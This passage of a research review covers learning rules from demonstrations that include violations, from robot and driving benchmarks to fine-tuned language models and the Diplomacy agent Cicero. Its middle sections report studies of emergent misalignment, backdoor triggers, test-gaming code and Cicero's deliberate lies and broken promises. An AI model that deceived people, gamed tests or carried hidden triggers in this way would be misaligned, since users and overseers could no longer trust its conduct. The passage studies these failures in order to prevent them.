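The last column matches the ten drivers at the stop sign if each passes it ten times. A majority vote would favor rolling. But if the analyst knows that drivers would roll through 95% of the time without a rule, they would expect about 5 stops, not 30. A rule that people usually break would explain the difference. In principle, an analyst who knows the reward can detect a rule that most people violate.

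This conclusion depends on the assumption that drivers would roll through 95% of the time without a rule. If they would do so 70% of the time, the same recordings contain no evidence of a rule. With β = 1, rolling is worth 2.9 more than stopping at 95% and 0.85 more at 70%, and the recordings don't show which value is right. An analyst who overestimates how much people want to save time will infer rules that don't exist.

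Using a single violation rate also means treating violations as random. If all five violations happened on the only five occasions when nobody was watching, a rate of 5% would be misleading, because people broke the rule every time they were alone.

Gaurav and colleagues describe a related method by Arie Glazier and others that treats a constraint as a penalty added to the known reward, which makes violations less likely rather than impossible.

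### Robots with a known limit

Neural network methods also avoid probabilities of exactly zero. They learn a permissibility φ(s,a), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that action a is allowed in situation s. The permissibility of a whole run is the product of the permissibilities of its steps.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object that this product is too strict because one doubtful step can make a whole run look unsafe. Small doubts also compound, so a run of 100 steps, each rated 99% permissible, has an overall rating of only 37%.

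*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested how violations affect methods that infer rules from demonstrations. It used five simulated robots, each with a limit on its position that conflicted with its reward. For example, the two-legged HalfCheetah earned reward for the distance it covered and could run backward more easily than forward, but it wasn't allowed to go more than 3 units behind the origin. A cart balancing a pole earned up to ten times as much on the left as on the right, but it wasn't allowed to go too far left. Programs that weren't given the limits tended to cross them because doing so earned more reward.

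The demonstrations came from programs that did know the limits. For the main tests, Liu and colleagues discarded every run that crossed one. They then gave the reward and the remaining demonstrations to four learning methods:

- GACL works like GAIL, but combines the known reward with a penalty for behavior unlike the demonstrators'.
- BC2L trains a similar discriminator but uses it as a constraint.
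- MECL uses the maximum-entropy likelihood.
- VICRL uses the same likelihood to estimate a range of possible constraints, which makes its policy more cautious.

The table shows how often the trained policies crossed the limit after learning from demonstrations without violations:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
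| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

Even perfect demonstrations often led to policies that broke the rule, and no method was best for every robot. The results varied widely between training runs.

Liu and colleagues then added random actions while generating the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs contained violations. As this share increased, the trained policies violated the limit more often and collected less reward before doing so. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80%. Liu and colleagues leave designing a method that can withstand violations to future work.

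MECL's training method may explain why it tolerated some contamination. Training raises the permissibility rating of what the demonstrators do and lowers the rating of what the learner does. A learner that doesn't yet know the limit spends a lot of time beyond it, because the reward is better there. If the demonstrators cross the limit only occasionally, the area beyond it still ends up with a low rating. The percentages also count every run with at least one violation, and a HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so the share of forbidden steps may have been much smaller than 80%.

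Violations committed for reward would be harder to handle. A demonstrator who enters the forbidden area to collect reward will tend to stay there, just as the learner would. If 80% of the demonstrators did this, they would visit the area about 80% as often as the unconstrained learner, leaving little difference from which to infer the rule. The benchmark doesn't test this case, because its violations came from random actions rather than the pursuit of reward.

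A low violation rate doesn't prove that a method has found the right rule either. Liu and colleagues compared learned and true constraints on seven-by-seven grids. Most methods produced policies that closely matched the demonstrators', but the learned constraints differed significantly from the true ones and usually covered more squares. The points of no return that Qadri and colleagues studied probably didn't cause this, because a robot on a grid can stop before it enters a forbidden square.

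### Highway tests

Liu and colleagues also built a driving simulator from recordings of German highways, divided into 3,041 short scenarios. The learner controlled one car while the others followed their recorded paths. The hidden rule was either a speed limit of 40 meters per second (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 meters from other vehicles.

The trained policies broke the speed rule in 14% to 33% of runs and the distance rule in 19% to 41%, depending on the method. GACL had the fewest violations of each rule but drove off the road much more often than the other methods and collected far less reward. When both rules applied at once, violation rates stayed about the same, but the policies collected less reward.

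The surrounding traffic was real, but the demonstrations again came from a program that had been given the rules. Liu and colleagues explain that they couldn't use human drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obey.

The experimenters also chose limits that would make a workable test. They rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 meters per second because many recorded cars were already going faster when a scenario began. The usually recommended two-second gap would be about 60 meters at the average speed, but even a program given this rule kept driving off the road to maintain the gap. The tests therefore measure how well the methods recover limits the experimenters set, not the norms of German drivers.

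### Rules that hold on average

Gaurav and colleagues developed a method for learning soft constraints, which limit only the average cost of behavior. The method alternates between two steps. It first trains the policy that earns the most reward while staying within the limit under the current cost function. It then adjusts the cost function to assign higher costs to the policies trained so far, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the limit. Eventually, the only way to earn as much reward as the demonstrators without exceeding the limit should be to behave as they do. Gaurav and colleagues proved that an idealized version reaches the demonstrators' policy if no other policy earns the same reward, but the practical version lacks this guarantee.

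They compared the learned cost functions with the true ones in four simple tasks. The table shows the mean squared error:

| Task | Soft constraints | Maximum-entropy method | GAIL-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cart and pole, moving right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cart and pole, staying in the middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

They also used real highway recordings, which had no true cost function to compare against, so they checked how often each method assigned a high cost to situations the recorded drivers had been in. The soft-constraint method did so least often. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that never assigned a high cost to anything would get a perfect score.

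Soft constraints can accommodate violations, but they also allow the learned policy to commit them. Suppose drivers roll through 20% of stop signs, and the analyst sets the limit at an average cost of 0.05 per sign. The demonstrators have to stay within this limit, so the program can assign a cost of at most 0.25 to each roll. A policy trained under that constraint may also roll through 20% of stop signs, and it will do so wherever rolling saves the most time.

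Gaurav and colleagues similarly suggest that if the demonstrations are flawed, their method would learn constraints under which those demonstrations are optimal. An analyst who wants full compliance could lower the limit after learning the cost function, but the demonstrations don't show what the limit should be.

### How bad each violation is

A person can supply this missing judgment by ranking the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to estimate how large the gaps between the groups are. The program keeps the known reward fixed and infers whether each feature of the environment is a constraint and how large the penalty for violating it should be.

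Their formula adds a margin m to the pairwise comparison used in T-REX. If r̄ is the average reward per step and β = 1, the probability that demonstration i ranks above demonstration j is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{\exp(\bar r_i - m)}{\exp(\bar r_i - m) + \exp(\bar r_j)}$$

With a larger margin, the better demonstration needs a bigger lead in reward to fit the ranking well. The analyst adjusts the margins until the gaps in the learned reward have the proportions the person specified.

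Asking rankers to compare the sizes of the gaps addresses a weakness of ordinary rankings. In the earlier example, drives A, B and C had totals of 10, 10 − 2c and 4, where c is the penalty for each violation, and the standard loss set c to 1.5 whatever the ranker believed. If the drives are equally long and the ranker says the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, then 2c = 2(6 − 2c), so c is 2.

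Papadimitriou and Brown tested their method on simulated robots and on a point moving toward a goal past two forbidden regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. They report that it inferred the severity of constraints more accurately than earlier methods, and it doesn't have to train a new policy for every constraint it considers. The method can learn from violations committed for gain, since the known reward includes that gain, but only if the person sorting the demonstrations treats them as violations.

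### Different rules for different people

Behavior that looks like a violation may instead follow a different rule. Trucks need longer gaps than cars, so a single distance rule learned from both could be wrong for each. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) sort demonstrators into latent types and learn a separate constraint for each.

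Their method, MMICRL, estimates how often each type takes each action in each situation. It assigns every demonstration to the type that makes the whole sequence most probable, learns what each type avoids, and trains a policy under the resulting constraint. It then repeats these steps. Using whole sequences matters because different types often behave alike at any given moment. For example, a truck and a car may drive the same way on an empty road until another vehicle appears ahead.

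Qiao and colleagues tested MMICRL on four kinds of simulated robots. The demonstrations for each kind came from two types with opposing limits, one moving forward and the other backward. The table shows how often the trained policies violated the limit for each of the two types:

| Robot | One constraint for everyone | Types sorted by single moments | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% | 0% / 0% |
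| Ant | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 31% / 25% |

Sorting whole demonstrations helped substantially, but violations remained common for two of the robots. In a preliminary highway test, MMICRL also distinguished cars that kept a gap of at least 20 meters from cars that kept at least 40 meters.

To see whether MMICRL could recover from early mistakes, Qiao and colleagues randomly mislabeled the demonstrator's type in 20% of the demonstrations in the first round of training. This had little effect on the final results, because later rounds could correct the labels. But every demonstrator still obeyed the rule for their own type, so the experiment didn't test whether MMICRL can handle violations.

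With the ten drivers at the stop sign, the method might put the three who always stop in one group and the seven who always roll in another. It could then learn a ban on rolling from the first group, because the second group's rolling stops would no longer count against it. But it would treat each group as obeying its own rule, and it wouldn't identify either rule as the shared norm. Violations within a group would also remain a problem. A driver who stops 95% of the time would probably be grouped with the three who always stop, which would add some rolling stops to that group's data.

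### Recent methods and labeled violations

Several recent methods still require demonstrators who follow the rules. Papadopoulos and Vouros designed SafeQIL to avoid judging a whole run by its worst step. It estimates the value of individual actions and tries to keep the values of actions in unfamiliar situations from exceeding those in the closest demonstrated situation. This makes the policy less likely to take risks for reward, but the method treats everything in the demonstrations as safe, including any violations.

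Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use demonstrations that obey the rules to learn how a robot moves. Their program then generates similar behavior that would have earned more reward, and treats it as probably forbidden because the demonstrators passed up that reward. This avoids collecting dangerous data, but a demonstrator who broke the rule for the extra reward would remove the evidence the method relies on.

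Two other methods, *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026), learn from labeled violations. Both use a set of "non-preferred" demonstrations and a set of unlabeled ones, and neither requires the reward to be specified. *SafeMIL* uses multiple instance learning, a technique for finding the individual items responsible for a label on a whole group. Given enough labeled drives, it could in principle identify the two seconds at the stop sign as the problem with an otherwise excellent drive. Its median safety performance across the test environments was 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method.

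*OSIL* recovered the true cost function in most of its test environments. It also tolerated some harmless demonstrations being labeled non-preferred. A judge who sees nothing wrong with rolling stops would make the opposite mistake and leave violations among the unlabeled demonstrations.

*DexDICE* warns that estimates of rewards and costs are unreliable when the unlabeled data contain an unknown mixture of safe and unsafe actions. In such data, an action without a label may be unsafe.

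## Experiments on language models trained on examples of misconduct

Language models also learn from written demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on a huge collection of text and trains it further on prompts paired with responses. This is behavior cloning, where the situation is the prompt plus the words so far and the action is the next word.

A simulated robot that copies a bad demonstration mostly learns a bad action. A language model has been trained on text by and about all kinds of people, so a bad demonstration can also change what kind of person it writes like.

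### Insecure code and villainous answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. Researchers usually test for it by asking a model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each and having another model grade the answers.

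The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o generate correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct ones didn't. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The size of the effect varies with the model and the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

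Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find what caused the misalignment. One pattern that had grown stronger was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" pattern to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misconduct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in open models to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

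Bayes' rule helps show how a few thousand examples could have this effect. Suppose a model can write like a careful programmer or a malicious one, and the malicious one starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 5% of programs and the malicious one in 50%, so each insecure program multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer by 10. The odds are about even after three such programs and about 1,000 to 1 after six. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it favors changes that make the examples more probable, and a change of character makes all of them more probable at once.

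Each secure program multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In this example, a malicious programmer ends up the more likely explanation if more than about 22% of the programs are insecure. Real models can also be trained on some bad data without failing the usual test. With 6,000 examples in total, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, and when 25% of the health advice was wrong. At 5% bad data, the models still passed, but the toxic persona pattern had already strengthened.

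### Removing the bad examples

The simplest treatment is to delete the bad examples before training and leave the prompts unchanged. If every bad example is deleted, the model has none to copy, and Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of good and bad examples suggest that missing a few may not matter much.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this second conclusion depends on how one tests the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, 22.3% of answers were misaligned.

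In another test, every recipe for fish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The good examples had taught the model to behave well when the topic was unrelated to fish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds, for one model, that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics makes the misalignment stronger.

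Deleting bad examples also discards whatever was useful in them, such as good documentation in an insecure program. If most examples contain a fault, deletion leaves little to learn from.

### Labeling quality

Conditional training keeps the bad examples and marks them as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied it in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) to a small model's initial training on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. The researchers put a marker meaning "good" before sentences that scored below a toxicity threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest. The model learned to predict both kinds of text along with their markers. To generate text with the trained model, the researchers started with the "good" marker.

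If the ten drivers' behavior at the stop sign were labeled this way, with stops marked good and rolls bad, the model would learn π(a | s, good) separately from π(a | s, bad). Given the good marker, it would always stop, even though 70% of the examples are rolls. It could still learn steering and braking from all the examples.

Ordinary training gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training on the same text reduced this to 0.0011, and the model performed similarly on other language tasks. Korbak and colleagues also tested deletion, discarding documents with low average scores and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Conditional training gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability, but deletion was better at following a Python style guide. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that deletion also scored highest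 on a test of writing working programs.

The toxicity figures come from the same classifier that supplied the labels, so they show that the model learned the classifier's standard, including any failure to recognize insults. Toxic sentences were also a small part of ordinary web text, so these results don't show how well the method works when most examples are bad.

### Asking for the bad behavior

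Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, changes the training prompts so that they request the fault. The developer removes the request after training. In the calculation above, a prompt that asks for insecure code would lead both the careful and the malicious programmer to write it. Each insecure program is then equally probable under both characters, so it gives no reason to switch from one character to the other.

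Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. They tested this on insecure code, on responses that exploit the way a harmless task is graded, and on answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. All three datasets normally cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behavior leads to broader misconduct, and the added sentence almost eliminated it. General abilities were about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the models still wrote insecure code when asked for code. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the sentence describes malice in general rather than insecure code specifically.

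The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), wrote a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, which targeted the narrow fault. They trained Qwen 2, a small open model, on programs that passed the one visible test by returning its expected answer and failed on everything else. In the training prompts they asked for this behavior, for example with "Your code should only work on the provided test case." When all of the examples were cheating programs, all four prompts reduced cheating, and two of them led the model to write more correct programs than before training. When half of the examples were cheating programs, all four prompts led to more correct programs than before training. The model apparently improved because it learned to write valid Python, even from programs that didn't solve the problem.

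Wichers and colleagues also offer a rough formula for choosing the request. Let t₀ be how strongly the untrained model shows the fault without the request, tₛ how strongly it does so with the request, and t* how strongly the training examples show it. If a share k of what the model learns with the request carries over to ordinary use, the strength of the fault after training is

$$t_{\text{after}} = t_0 + k\,(t^* - t_s)$$

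Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time, all the examples cheat, and k = 1. A weak request that makes the untrained model cheat 20% of the time leaves a cheating rate of 85% after training. A strong request that makes it cheat 90% of the time leaves a rate of only 15%. In four of the five cases examined, requests that drew out more of the fault protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the requests had no effect on Qwen 2 before training, so according to the formula it shouldn't have benefited.

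The same formula predicts that if a request for one useful trait also brings out another, training will teach less of both. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both playful and empathetic. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning either trait.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. On a task where a model learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" largely failed. Safety training can also interfere. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many requests for harmful advice fail to elicit it from the untrained model, possibly because the model refuses.

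### The treatments compared

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) compared deletion and inoculation on the same data. In each of six tests, every response showed a trait that the model was meant to learn, and 95% also showed a fault. One dataset gave financial advice in technical language, and most of the advice was reckless. Another gave advice on extreme sports with some historical background, and most of the advice was dangerous.

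They also tested a combined method, stratified inoculation. It adds the request, such as "You give reckless financial advice," only to the faulty examples. It repeats the clean 5% of examples until they make up a quarter of the training data, and pairs them with varied prompts that don't ask for the fault. In each table cell, the first figure is for finance and the second is for sports. The scores for the fault and the useful trait are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

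| Training | Fault | Useful trait | Misaligned elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.0 / 16.1 | 48.9 / 2.0 | 3.3% / 7.1% |
| All examples, 95% faulty | 89.9 / 81.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 76.0% / 33.9% |
| Faulty examples deleted | 13.0 / 35.7 | 34.2 / 40.0 | 4.0% / 6.3% |
| Inoculation of every example | 76.7 / 58.3 | 87.9 / 76.7 | 28.5% / 11.0% |
| Stratified inoculation | 17.4 / 22.5 | 80.1 / 83.0 | 12.6% / 2.1% |
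| Full-size dataset, all clean | 4.8 / 26.7 | 83.1 / 81.9 | 17.4% / 4.0% |

Deletion prevented most of the misconduct but left too few examples to teach the useful trait. Plain inoculation preserved the trait, but it did much more to stop the spread of misconduct than to stop the reckless advice itself. Stratified inoculation came close to matching the results of training on a full set of clean examples, which a developer in this position doesn't have.

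The model trained after deletion had only a twentieth as much training as the others in the table. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated its clean examples to make up the difference, it learned most of the useful traits and, across varied prompts, showed the faults even less often than the model trained with stratified inoculation. But nearly half of its financial answers were too garbled to score. The table's last column is also less certain than it looks, because it counts only coherent answers, and the finance model trained on all-clean data gave fewer than 260 of them in each set of 1,200.

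Plain inoculation performed less well in a later test. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that plain inoculation on sports data reduced Qwen's score for the fault under ordinary prompts from 0.887 to 0.285, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model retained only 19.3% of the useful trait, compared with 89.7% without inoculation. In OLMo, another open model, plain inoculation halved retention of the trait and left the fault unchanged. Stratified inoculation retained 96.2% of the trait in Qwen and 48.5% in OLMo.

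### When the misconduct returns

An inoculated model has learned to misbehave when asked, but prompts that don't ask for misbehavior can also trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with insecure code and the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. The inoculated GPT-4.1 behaved well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code gave misaligned answers when told the same thing.

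Another of their datasets mixed 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models made this claim at most 1% of the time without the request used in training, but nearly always with it. Some also made the claim when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

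Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that a prompt's similarity in wording to the training prompts only partly predicts whether it brings the behavior back. A prompt is more likely to do so if it produces internal activity similar to that produced by the training prompts. A developer therefore can't find all the triggers by reading the training prompts.

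A model gives fewer misaligned answers when it is trained on responses that it wrote itself after seeing the request. For GPT-4.1 trained to give false answers to trivia questions, Dubiński and colleagues found 11.6% misaligned answers under the original request, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training responses. Milder variants of the request no longer had any effect. The method didn't work equally well for every model.

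Researchers have also replaced the request with an invented token that no user would type. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts such a token before hazardous biology answers and pairs the same questions with refusals when the token is absent. This resembles conditional training, but only the bad examples are marked. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), however, a model trained with prompts containing such a token became more misaligned under all three new prompts that the researchers tried.

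### Violations that nobody has marked

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers made the bad examples themselves or had a model write them, so they knew exactly which ones to delete, label or inoculate. Real violations are unmarked, so deletion and conditional training require judging each example. Plain inoculation requires only a description of the fault, because every example can get the same request.

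One of Tan and colleagues' tests comes close to the case where violations are not marked. They mixed 6,000 insecure programs with 6,000 secure ones and put a secret trigger in the prompts of the insecure ones. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. They then added a sentence to every training example telling the model that it was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This largely disabled the trigger, although the sentence neither named the trigger nor marked which examples were insecure. An analyst with driving records might similarly describe a driver who rolls through stop signs when the road is empty. To write that description, the analyst would need to know both the rule and when people break it, which is most of what the analyst hoped to learn.

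Inoculating examples that have no fault seems fairly safe. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance, though one model became worse at following instructions. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some examples and found that treating clean examples as faulty did little harm, while treating faulty ones as clean brought back much of the fault. Doubtful examples should therefore count as faulty. But the labeling errors were random rather than systematic, and the study didn't test selecting clean examples from unlabeled data.

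Emergent misalignment is also a poor detector of unmarked violations. Tan and colleagues' dataset of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, contained no moral violations but still caused it. A violation that most people commit might not cause it. If careful and malicious drivers are equally likely to roll through an empty stop sign, a rolling stop is no evidence of a driver's character, and the model would learn only to roll through empty stop signs.

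### Cicero and the liars of Diplomacy

People playing the board game *Diplomacy* send each other messages full of deliberate lies, because lying can help them win. The seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played the game with people online. It had learned to negotiate from human players' messages.

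Cicero's developers wanted it to be largely honest. They labeled each training message with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. A liar's actual moves would have been misleading labels, so the developers inferred the moves with a model trained on a subset of the data they judged truthful. The language model then learned to write messages that matched given moves. During a game, a separate planning program chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. This is a form of conditional training in which the label gives the planned moves instead of a grade.

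*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, found many deceptions in Cicero's games that Cicero's makers hadn't reported. When playing France, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. As Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. It also told a lie that helped it pass for a human player with a girlfriend. These examples were selected, so they show that Cicero deceived people but not how often.

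In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently beat its opponents but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, and the researchers attribute its success to strategy. This doesn't contradict the survey, because a player can lie often and still do it badly.

The way Cicero's makers labeled the messages may explain some of the deceptions. A message that matches the current plan is honest when Cicero sends it, but Cicero can break the promise if its planner later finds a better move. This could explain the attack on Russia, but not a promise that was false from the start. The labels consisted of moves, so they couldn't mark a lie about a girlfriend, which no move would make true or false.

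## Simulated communities: inferring norms from conduct and sanctions

In most of the experiments on language models, researchers had already marked the bad examples. Members of a community do some of this marking themselves when they give up something they want in order to follow a norm, or object when someone else breaks it. Researchers have built simulated communities to test whether a newcomer can work out the norms from this evidence. Because the researchers choose the norms, they can check the newcomer's answer.

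### Why shared restraint is evidence

Suppose people walking through a park to a school, a shop and a bus stop could all save time by crossing the same lawn, but nearly all of them go around it. One person's detour could be a matter of taste. If a dozen people with different destinations make the detour, a norm against walking on the grass is a simpler explanation than a dozen tastes that happen to agree.

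Suppose 20% of people would go around the lawn for reasons of their own, and 80% would if there were a norm. Each detour then multiplies the odds of a norm by 4, and each shortcut divides them by 4. If seven people out of ten go around, the odds rise by a factor of 256.

This calculation treats people's private reasons as independent. If the lawn is muddy, everyone has the same private reason to avoid it, so ten detours are hardly better evidence of a norm than one. When people share an interest in breaking a norm, the calculation overstates the evidence against it. With the same numbers, the ten drivers at the empty stop sign, seven of whom roll through, would lower the odds of a norm by a factor of 256.

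### How people infer a norm

Tan and Ong built their model of the tray scene on this idea, with a diner and an onlooker who have separate desires but face the same norm. They compared three versions. In the first, a norm affects behavior both directly and by changing what people want. In the second it affects behavior only directly, and in the third only by changing desires. Some participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely someone who doesn't want to return a tray would be to return it anyway if a norm existed. Tan and Ong put the average estimates into each version and compared its conclusions with those of other participants, who had seen what the diner and onlooker did.

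Tan and Ong also tested a scene in which a pedestrian drops paper in the street, and belief in the norm changed as it had for the tray. Across both scenes, all three versions correlated with the judgments at between 0.83 and 0.98, while a model without desires reached only 0.38 and 0.46. A model without norms did as well as the first version for trays (0.94) but worse for littering (0.77 compared with 0.93). The littering scene therefore gives clearer evidence that people treat norms and desires as separate causes.

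Before they saw anyone act, many participants were already certain that the norms existed. The experiment therefore shows more about how a violation lowers belief in a norm than about how compliance raises it. Neither scene had a right answer, so the experiment measured how people infer norms but not whether they infer them correctly.

### Learning from violations alone, or from compliance alone

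Early methods for software agents relied on either conduct or sanctions as evidence of norms. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, simulated a restaurant where an agent had to discover that customers should tip. The agent looked for events that tend to occur together, called association rules, to find out which conduct leads to sanctions. This method requires violations that somebody punishes. If every customer tips, nobody is scolded for not tipping, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

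Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe the reverse approach, which they first presented in 2013. Their program infers people's goals from their actions and lists other ways of reaching the same goals. Anything that people could have done but never did may be forbidden, and anything they always did may be obligatory. For example, if travelers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a ban on passing through London.

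In the basic version, a single violation permanently removes an obligation from the list. Oren and Meneguzzi fix this by counting the cases for and against each norm and keeping the norms whose ratio of for to against exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a norm that people follow 80% of the time passes with a ratio of 4, but one they follow 70% of the time fails with a ratio of 2.3. The analyst has to choose the threshold without knowing the violation rate.

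The program can also make mistakes when everyone complies. It may report an obligation where people had no alternative or chose the easiest option. It may also report a ban on a harmless place that people can reach only through forbidden ones. In a simulated road network, an earlier version found the norms when every driver complied, but it produced many false obligations when it had data on only a few trips.

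Scheutz and Little use an even stricter rule in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If their program has seen only one action in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats those as permitted and all others as forbidden. A shopper trained this way in a simulated supermarket broke no norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparently obligatory action may only be the best one available. A shoplifter among the demonstrators would cause a worse error, because the program would treat leaving without paying as permitted.

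### Weighing both kinds of evidence

The developers of the two early approaches then combined them. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that watches agents travel through a network and tracks the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms. It updates the odds after every trip, once for the route and once for any sanctions along the way.

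For the route, the program assumes that an agent ignores the norm with probability ρ and otherwise chooses among the routes it allows:

$$P(\text{route} \mid \text{norm}) = \rho\,P(\text{route} \mid \text{no norm}) + (1-\rho)\,P(\text{route} \mid \text{norm, compliance})$$

Suppose an agent has three equally good routes, a norm forbids one of them, and ρ is 30%. The norm reduces the probability of the forbidden route from 33% to 10% and raises that of each other route to 45%. Each trip on the forbidden route multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.3, and each trip on another route multiplies them by 1.35. If 10 trips out of 100 use the forbidden route, the odds still rise by a factor of about 3 million. As in the earlier calculation with a violation rate, occasional violations are evidence against a norm but do not rule it out.

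The program uses three probabilities for sanctions: that others notice a violation, that they sanction a violation they notice, and that they punish someone for a reason unrelated to norms. So it can account for both unpunished violations and unfair punishments.

In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) tested inferring norms from both conduct and sanctions, with 1,932 candidate norms, seven of which were real. The inferred norms allowed 96% of the behavior that complied with the real ones when agents ignored the real norms 1% of the time, and 85% when agents ignored them 30% of the time. In both cases, about a third of the behavior that the inferred norms allowed broke a real norm. Methods that used only sanctions or only compliance did much worse.

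Checking every candidate requires a finite list. Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a grammar that can generate endless combinations of conditions and exceptions. They searched it by randomly changing a rule and usually keeping the changes that made it explain the data better. In their test, a robot arm sorted blocks into three zones. After placing a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, although square blocks could also go in zone 3.

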